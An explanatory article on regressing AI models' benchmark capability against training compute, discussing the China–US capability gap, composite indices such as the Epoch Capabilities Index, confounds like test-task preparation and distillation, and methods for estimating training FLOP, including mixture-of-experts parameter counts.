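# Regressing AI model capability on training compute across developers and countries

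## What is being regressed on what, and why

A regression of AI capability on training compute estimates how AI models' test performance varies with the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Researchers gather finished models from several developers, plot test performance against training compute, and find the line or curve that runs closest to the points. They then check which models lie above or below it, and whether one developer's models consistently fall on the same side.

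Much of the current interest comes from comparing China and the United States. Leading Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the compute of their American counterparts. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that collects data on AI models, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet by Epoch AI's count, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only seven months on average between 2023 and 2025. Either compute matters less than most of the field supposes, or Chinese developers make up for having less of it in some other way.

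In September 2026, there were two competing explanations for that "something else". *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the FBI and two other US agencies had alleged that six Chinese companies bought subscriptions to American models in bulk and trained on the outputs. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Analysts said that Chinese laboratories, short of chips, had found much more efficient ways to compute attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to all the others. Either explanation is hard to assess without knowing whether a lag of months is small. That depends on how much capability ordinarily increases with a tenfold increase in compute, which a regression estimates.

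### The terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and leading models have billions or trillions of them. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training it processes trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors.

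Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed.) For an ordinary language model, a rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses this rule throughout. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens thus needs 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Large models from 2025 range from a few times 10²⁴ to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

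Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the formula should count only those active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. Counting all 235 billion would overstate its training compute more than tenfold, an error as big as the gap between the two countries' developers.

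Qwen3-235B-A22B is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters. Developers of closed models sell access without releasing the parameters. For a regression, the difference matters mostly because outsiders know less about closed models. They can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but Epoch AI lists the training compute of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading American closed models of late 2025, as unknown.

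The other number, capability, comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that researchers use to compare models. Because any single benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities, some researchers combine many of them into a capability index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.

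Reasoning models and distillation both weaken the relationship between a model's training compute and its score. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that this takes extra compute in training and at every use, but only the first counts toward the training total. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's training compute excludes the teacher's, so a distilled model can look very efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Bengio and colleagues add that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher.

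### The simplest regression

With one capability number and one compute number per model, the simplest equation is

capability = a + b · log₁₀(compute) + residual

The slope, b, is the number of points that each tenfold increase in training compute adds. Because compute is on a log scale, a step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP counts as much as a step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second takes ten times as many operations. The constant, a, sets the height of the line. It is the prediction for a model trained with a single operation, so it has no practical meaning alone. The residual is the model's actual result minus the result the line predicts for its compute.

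Suppose three invented models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have scores on an invented capability index. Least squares, the usual fitting method, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Here it gives a = −110 and b = 10.

| Invented model | Training compute (FLOP) | Actual score | Score on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10²⁴ | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Birch | 10²⁵ | 146 | 140 | +6 |
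| Cedar | 10²⁵ | 134 | 140 | −6 |

Alder lies on the line. Birch scores 146, which is 6 points above the line. The line reaches 146 at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Birch performs like a typical model with four times its compute. That multiple, 10 to the power of 6/10, is Birch's compute factor. Cedar performs like a typical model with a quarter of its compute. Birch and Cedar used the same amount of training compute, but Birch's compute factor is 16 times Cedar's.

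Suppose an observer knows only two of the models. If the models are Alder and Cedar, Alder has a tenth of Cedar's compute and trails it by 4 points, which suggests that compute matters little. If they are Alder and Birch, Alder has a tenth of Birch's compute and trails it by 16 points, which suggests that compute matters a great deal. In either case, the observer would be mistaking a residual for a slope. The Chinese-American comparison also provides only one ratio of compute and one gap in capability, so it cannot separate the effect of compute from everything else. An analyst needs many models at many levels of compute to do that.

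Real models scatter at least as widely as the invented ones. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scores 139. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, released within weeks of Grok 3, took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 137. Grok 3 used about 100 times as much compute but scores only two points higher, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. This pair does not give a reliable estimate of the slope, for the reason just given. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size.

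### One laboratory's scaling law and a fit across many

The idea that capability rises predictably with compute comes from experiments of a different kind. A scaling law, in its original sense, is a regularity that researchers find by training a series of models themselves. They hold the design, the data recipe and the code fixed, vary only the number of parameters and tokens, and record the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the logarithm of the error falls in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rises. Hoffmann and colleagues followed in 2022 with a version that treats parameters and data separately. In the notation of Mertens and colleagues, slightly simplified, it runs

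loss = F + A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and F a floor that remains however large both become. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from their runs.

Since nothing else changes from run to run, the slope of such a law is the effect of compute for that recipe only. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that experimenters often fit these laws on three to five models from one family, and that the predictions hold only for the way that family scales. A better recipe can make the line steeper as well as higher. Epoch AI describes a study in which the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM network for the same loss at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times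 less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Controlled runs also tend to be small. The study's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its conclusions about models at 10²³ are extrapolations.

A fit across finished models from many developers avoids the problem of scale, since these are the models people use. Its outcome is usually a benchmark score, which is closer than loss to what most readers care about. But the comparison is less controlled. Algorithms, training data and staff differ between developers along with compute, so the slope includes the effects of whatever tends to vary with compute. If the developers with the most compute also hire the best researchers, the fitted line will be too steep, because part of the researchers' contribution will be attributed to compute. If developers with little compute make up for it by distilling their rivals' models, the line will be too flat. Both probably happen, and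 the equation above can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

Differences in release date cause a similar problem. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about six times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scores eleven points lower than the DeepSeek-V3 version released two years later. At least part of that gap comes from shared progress, the rise over time in the capability any developer can get from a given amount of compute. Over longer periods, newer models also tend to use more training compute, so a regression that omits release dates will attribute some of the shared progress to compute.

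Researchers have handled differences between developers in several ways. According to *Sloth* (2024), a later method for predicting scores, Owen's best-performing fits of 2024 gave all model families the same parameters. Ruan and colleagues let families differ, but only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ignoring systematic differences between families may reduce predictive accuracy. The error can be large when estimating a rate of progress. One of Epoch AI's researchers assumed in an earlier paper that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. He says a critic, Parker Whitfill, showed that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. The direct remedy is to add terms for developer and date to the equation, as Mertens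 and colleagues do with 809 models.

### Who uses the results

The most immediate use of the regression is in assessing export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China on the theory that less compute means weaker models, and the slope estimates how much weaker. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described Chinese models as several months or more behind and Chinese laboratories as short of compute, partly because of the controls. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, urges policymakers to tighten the controls and also to disrupt the distillation of American models. A steep slope supports tighter controls. Disrupting distillation matters only if copied outputs explain a good part of the Chinese developers' positive residuals, which the residuals alone cannot show.

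Forecasters want the same equation with time included, because it shows how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A developer that stayed at a tenth of the leader's present compute but benefited fully from shared progress would match the leader's present capability after one year at the central rate, about seven months at the fastest and more than three years at the slowest. This range matters for the Chinese-American puzzle because a lag of months would be unremarkable at the fastest rate but a serious anomaly at the slowest.

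The remaining use is to judge whether a lead can last. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States is far enough ahead to slow frontier research for safety's sake, because its real advantage is a roughly nine-to-one lead in compute, not the few months by which its models are ahead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) focus instead on the gap that would remain if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other channels. If the derived part is large, an American slowdown would also slow China.

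These arguments use "compute" to mean different things. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio compares countries, and he puts the ratio between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5. Epoch AI's tenfold figure for Anthropic compares a year's spending, and AI companies in general put most of that spending into experiments. The regression uses only the compute used to train each model. A country with nine times the chips may spread them over more companies, more experiments or more users, so its best model did not necessarily use nine times the training compute.

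## Choosing a measure of capability

Any error in the capability measure becomes part of the residual. If a benchmark favors one developer's models by five points, and the slope is ten points per tenfold increase in compute, as in the invented example, that developer will appear to use its compute about three times as efficiently as it really does. An analyst can use the score on one benchmark or an index that combines many, and the two distort residuals in different ways.

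### A single benchmark

The score on a single benchmark is easy to interpret: it is the share of questions a model answered correctly, and every model faced the same questions. On multiple-choice tests, though, part of that share is luck. If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, where g is the chance of guessing correctly. Solving for k gives the usual correction:

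corrected score = (s − g) / (1 − g)

With ten options per question, g is 0.1. A model that scores 55% has a corrected score of 0.45/0.9, or 50%, which means it knew 50 answers out of 100 and guessed five more correctly. The correction matters most for weak models. A raw score of 28% becomes 20% on a ten-option test but only 4% on a four-option test. The formula assumes blind guessing, so it gives too much credit to a model that can rule out some options. A model that scores below chance gets a negative corrected score, which the analyst must drop or adjust before converting to log-odds.

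Faulty questions cause a similar problem at the top of the scale, because they prevent any model from scoring 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports a 43% error rate in the three lower tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The highest possible score on those tiers was therefore about 57%, so a model that scored 40% had solved about 70% of the sound problems.

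Benchmarks lose information about capability near 0% and 100%, and no correction can restore it. On the curve that Epoch AI has fitted for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model at 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should score 25%, a model at 150 should score 72%, one at 160 about 96%, and one at 170 about 99%. If the test had 200 questions, the difference in score between models at 140 and 150 would be about eleven times its standard error from sampling alone. Between 160 and 170, the same difference in capability would produce a difference in score only two and a half times its standard error. In a regression, models near the ceiling therefore make extra compute appear to add no capability.

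Test designers can widen the useful range by mixing easy and hard questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that spreading a fixed number of questions over many levels of difficulty leaves few at each level, which makes the measurements noisier. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its index because leading models had saturated it.

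Benchmarks also rank models differently. Zhang and two colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.52. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in opposite orders about a quarter of the time. An analyst who uses one benchmark could therefore find a developer effect that another benchmark would reverse.

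### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A simple average of benchmark scores won't solve this, because developers and testers run different models on different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

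Here score(m, b) is the score of model m on benchmark b, C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When C_m equals D_b, the predicted score is 50%. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. The benchmark's slope, α_b, which is separate from the slope on compute, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty on the ECI scale but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

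Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B help to place A and C on a common scale. Because the method depends on these overlaps, the researchers left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores, with a small penalty on large values.

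The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding one to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Only differences between values on this scale are meaningful. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

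For the regression, the method's most important feature is that it estimates capability from benchmark scores alone, without using training compute, release dates or developers' names. If it also used compute, on the assumption that models with more compute are more capable, it would raise the estimates for high-compute models and lower those for low-compute models. This would pull models toward the regression line and shrink the residuals that the regression is meant to measure. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and they could not have built that result into the index.

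They assumed that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well, since the predictions explain 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The rate of progress at the frontier also barely depends on which tests are used. Dropping benchmarks at random 100 times gave a median rate of 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set. But *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which works with individual questions, reports that a single scale across six benchmarks gave worse results than a separate scale for each. A stable overall trend also doesn't guarantee stable differences between developers, because random omissions rarely remove all the tests of one skill.

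The spacing of the scale is partly a convention too. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well. The scores therefore don't determine how far apart two models are when both are near the same end of a test's range. Very new benchmarks have this problem because almost every model scores near 0% on them, and the researchers think their method overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

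### The ECI in late 2026

The ECI is Epoch AI's continuously updated version of this index. In late 2026 it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards. For the remaining 14, mostly older benchmarks such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, it uses scores that developers reported for their own models. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report selectively, and it relies on the other two sources to limit the effect.

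Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the equation above but replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit. The fit estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and a range of plausible capabilities for each model, which Epoch AI reports as a mean and a 90% interval. Epoch AI now sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two therefore have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the corrections for guessing and faulty questions.

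The intervals are wide compared with many of the gaps people discuss. In Epoch AI's data on frontier models, OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5), and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two weeks earlier, scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, so a regression that treats both scores as exact will overstate its precision.

Scores can also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and every new result can shift the other scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in September. Five weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a score of 166 for the same model. That change is as large as the lead OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had over Fable 5.1 in September. Anyone who publishes a regression on the ECI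 should therefore give the date they downloaded the scores.

When a model has several settings, such as levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI's index uses the model's highest score on each benchmark. A regression of the index on training compute will therefore count the benefit of a reasoning model's extra thinking as training efficiency. Using the highest score is still sensible if the aim is to find the most that a model can do.

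### How the choice can favor a developer

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index. Barry and Lee found that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on an index built only from software engineering benchmarks. Changing the measure moved the gap between the two developers by five points, with the same models and compute. Astra reached 170 on mathematics alone, a record at the time.

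These differences follow a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the ECI data. This technique looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component gives positive weight to every benchmark listed and captures about half of the variation, so it resembles general capability. The second, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

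The second component is only borderline significant when compared with random data. The analysis also filled in missing scores using the most similar models, which are often from the same developer, and this may have made the families look more distinct than they are. But other evidence supports the component. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Ho and colleagues predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things.

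Results from later models strengthen the case. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software has lasted through most generations, while its shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) found the reverse profile in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on 206 new tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance but did poorly at software engineering.

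A composite index reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because someone still chooses the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. An index with many programming tests will therefore favor Anthropic's models, and in a regression on that index, the advantage will look like more efficient use of compute.

### How preparing for tests creates false efficiency

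Specialization at least reflects something a model does well, but a residual can also come from practice at taking tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish such practice, which they call training on the test task, from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. Training on the test task means preparing a model for a type of test, for instance by adding exam-style questions to its training data or choosing the data mixture that raises benchmark scores. They don't consider it cheating, but it takes very little compute and can raise scores a great deal, so in a regression the gain will look like efficiency.

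To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models, meaning models without later tuning for chat, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + error

where C is training compute, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the point on the log scale below which models do no better than chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal compute. (If N marked one developer's models instead, θ would be a developer effect.) They chose the date because developers' technical reports began to mention such preparation in late 2023.

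The newer models were ahead by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The advantage almost disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems.

| Comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Test | Gap in points | Gap after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
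| Newer models against older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra training against the same models without it | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with extra training against the same models without it | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer models against older ones | ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer models against older ones | HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The middle rows come from a controlled experiment. The researchers trained only some copies of the older models on the task, which created a gap much like the one between old and new models. Training all the copies closed it. The last two rows help rule out memorization. ARC and HellaSwag don't list the answer options in their usual format, and newer models had almost no advantage on them. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, a large gap appeared. A model that had memorized the questions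 should have done well in either format, so the newer models were probably better at multiple choice.

The same adjustment removed a difference between developers. At equal compute, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models scored higher than Meta's Llama 2 models and the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, and no Pythia model did better than chance. After all three families received the same small amount of extra training, they followed nearly the same trend. A regression on the original scores would have made Alibaba, a Chinese developer, look more efficient than the other two.

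After equal preparation, compute explained 99% of the variation in scores on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K, more than before the adjustment, so the tests still separated stronger models from weaker ones. One limitation is that the method measures a model's potential, whereas customers use the finished product. Good preparation has real value for them, but it isn't evidence that the developer turns compute into general capability more efficiently.

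Later work supports and refines the finding. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained each of the 61 models for each benchmark before testing it, which raised the average agreement between rankings from 0.52 to 0.76. One weakness of the method is that the result depends on the choice of training data, as Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. On one mathematics test, switching data sets changed a model's accuracy by over 16%. Their alternative trains a model on a single worked example and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its most common response.

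Wang and Heckel applied this to an Alibaba model built for mathematics and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average in published results, but the gap nearly vanished after equal preparation. Some of the 27 points may come from differences in how the original papers ran their tests. However, the versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead. Distillation can evidently add capability that remains after equal preparation, so an analyst needs something other than a test for familiarity to detect it.

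Evidence about the current index is weaker. Using only benchmarks created since 2024, Ho and colleagues compared those on which major developers had reported scores with those on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, or roughly three ECI points, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison averages over all models, so it doesn't show whether some developers prepare for benchmarks more than others, and only unequal preparation would change the residuals. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize harder for benchmarks, which would make those models look closer to closed ones than they are.

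Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most models have no public statistics on the overlap between training and test data, and outsiders can't calculate them without access to the training data. Private tests are a partial solution, and Artificial Analysis gave them more weight in its September 2026 index to prevent gaming. Developers can't train on a private test's questions, but they can still practice its format. New kinds of tasks are harder to prepare for. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. A model can therefore score high on the ECI without being competent at a job, though this doesn't show that the ECI ranks models wrongly.

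### A rule for choosing, and checks to run

The best main measure for comparing models across developers and several years is a broad index built without using compute, dates or developers' names. A single benchmark is a good second measure if one tester ran all the models under the same conditions and most of them score between about 10% and 90% after correction. An analyst should attribute a developer's residual to efficiency only if it keeps its sign and most of its size under both measures and in the checks below.

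| Check | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of subjects | Rebuild the index without software tests, then without mathematics | The developer's residual changes sign |
| Exposure to tests | Compare older public tests with private tests, or with tests newer than the model | The residual shrinks on the unfamiliar tests |
| Preparation | Give all the open-weight models the same task training, then test them again | The gap between developers closes |
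| Ends of the scale | Leave out scores below 10% or above 90% | The slope or the residual moves noticeably |
| Uncertainty | Repeat the regression with capabilities drawn from each model's interval | The residual is often near zero |

Epoch AI's online tool lets users build an index from their own selection of benchmarks, which makes the check on subjects fairly easy. However, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the tool rescales every version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so an analyst can use it to see whether a developer is stronger in software than in mathematics, but not whether compute improves one faster than the other. The preparation check has a more serious limitation, because it requires access to a model's parameters. For most closed models, outsiders can detect such preparation only with private and newly written tests.

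## Estimating how much compute each model used

An error in the estimate of a model's training compute changes its residual, just as an error in its score does. With the invented slope of ten points per tenfold increase in compute, overstating a model's compute by a factor of two raises its predicted score, and so lowers its residual, by about three points. Errors of that size are common. Many developers of open-weight models publish enough for a good estimate, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish so little that compute estimates for a single one of their models can differ by a factor of sixty.

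### Counting the operations

The most direct method counts the arithmetic. As a token passes through a model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again. This is where the rule of six operations per parameter per token comes from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

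If the developer runs through the data more than once, every pass counts toward the tokens.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its database, uses the original 2017 transformer as a worked example. The model had about 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives 6 × 2.13 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁹ = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the embedding tables, which hold about 62 million of the parameters but require no multiplication, because the model only looks tokens up in them. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, these tables hold too small a share of the parameters to matter.

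### Counting the chips

The other standard method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform in ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

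Epoch AI uses the largest version of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI image model, as an example. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. The V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50% utilization, it would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

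Chips also run faster when they use less precise numbers, so the analyst has to know the number format. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model on one V100 for a week but didn't report the format, so its compute is uncertain by a factor of four. When developers give no format, Epoch AI generally assumes 16-bit arithmetic if the chip has special circuits for it. Utilization is also hard to find. In a study of frontier models released since 2018, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

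Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is what the training run cost. Dividing that cost by the hourly rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, which can then be converted to FLOP. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI inferred that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows the number of parameters and training tokens, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. The best evidence comes from a model for which both methods are possible.

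### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model, so an analyst has to choose which parameters to count. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

With active parameters: 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

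With total parameters: 6 × 6.71 × 10¹¹ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second figure, 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 18 times the first, 3.3 × 10²⁴. The first should be right because inactive parameters do no arithmetic on a token, and DeepSeek's chip use confirms it. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. The first figure implies that each chip averaged 343 trillion operations per second, about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of roughly 990 trillion. The second implies an average of 6,200 trillion, more than three times the chip's peak even in the faster 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of the work.

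The 8-bit format could lead someone who had only the chip-hours to overestimate compute. At 30% to 50% utilization, the 8-bit peak gives 5.7 × 10²⁴ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly two to three times the correct figure. The 16-bit peak gives 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that contains the correct figure.

Using total parameters would lower DeepSeek-V3's residual by almost 13 points at the invented slope. It would also reverse the earlier comparison with GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 would appear to have used almost three times as much compute as GPT-4, when it used about a sixth as much. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total-parameter estimate, so their regression understates its efficiency.

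The mistake causes a larger error for newer models, because they activate a smaller share of their parameters. The table's figures for every model except DeepSeek-V3 come from Thompson (2026), who runs the website LifeArchitect and is not the Thompson who worked with Mertens. Some of his token counts may be estimates, but the last column doesn't depend on them.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP from active | FLOP from total | Overstatement |
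|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 18 times |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 30 trillion | 9.2 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 23 times |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 31 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 33 times |

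Inactive parameters still give a model more room to store what it learns. If this makes a mixture-of-experts model outperform other models with the same training compute, the advantage belongs in its residual.

### Estimates for closed models

Epoch AI gives each compute estimate in its database a confidence label, intended as a 90% interval. "Confident" means the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded value, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. At ten points per tenfold increase in compute, errors of those sizes would shift the predicted score by about 5, 10 and 15 points in either direction.

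Compute estimates tend to be least certain for the developers people most want to compare. Epoch AI's list from around mid-2025 has 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, differ by up to a factor of 62. The same list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently inferred from the model's benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data center and other evidence to estimate that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, training took between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

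The highest figure, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is hard to reconcile with the hardware, because 100,000 H100s at 35% utilization would need more than three and a half years to perform that much computation. The middle range fits a remark by Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in a page of notes titled *GPT-4.5*. He said that OpenAI had to train across several clusters and was "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, that would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

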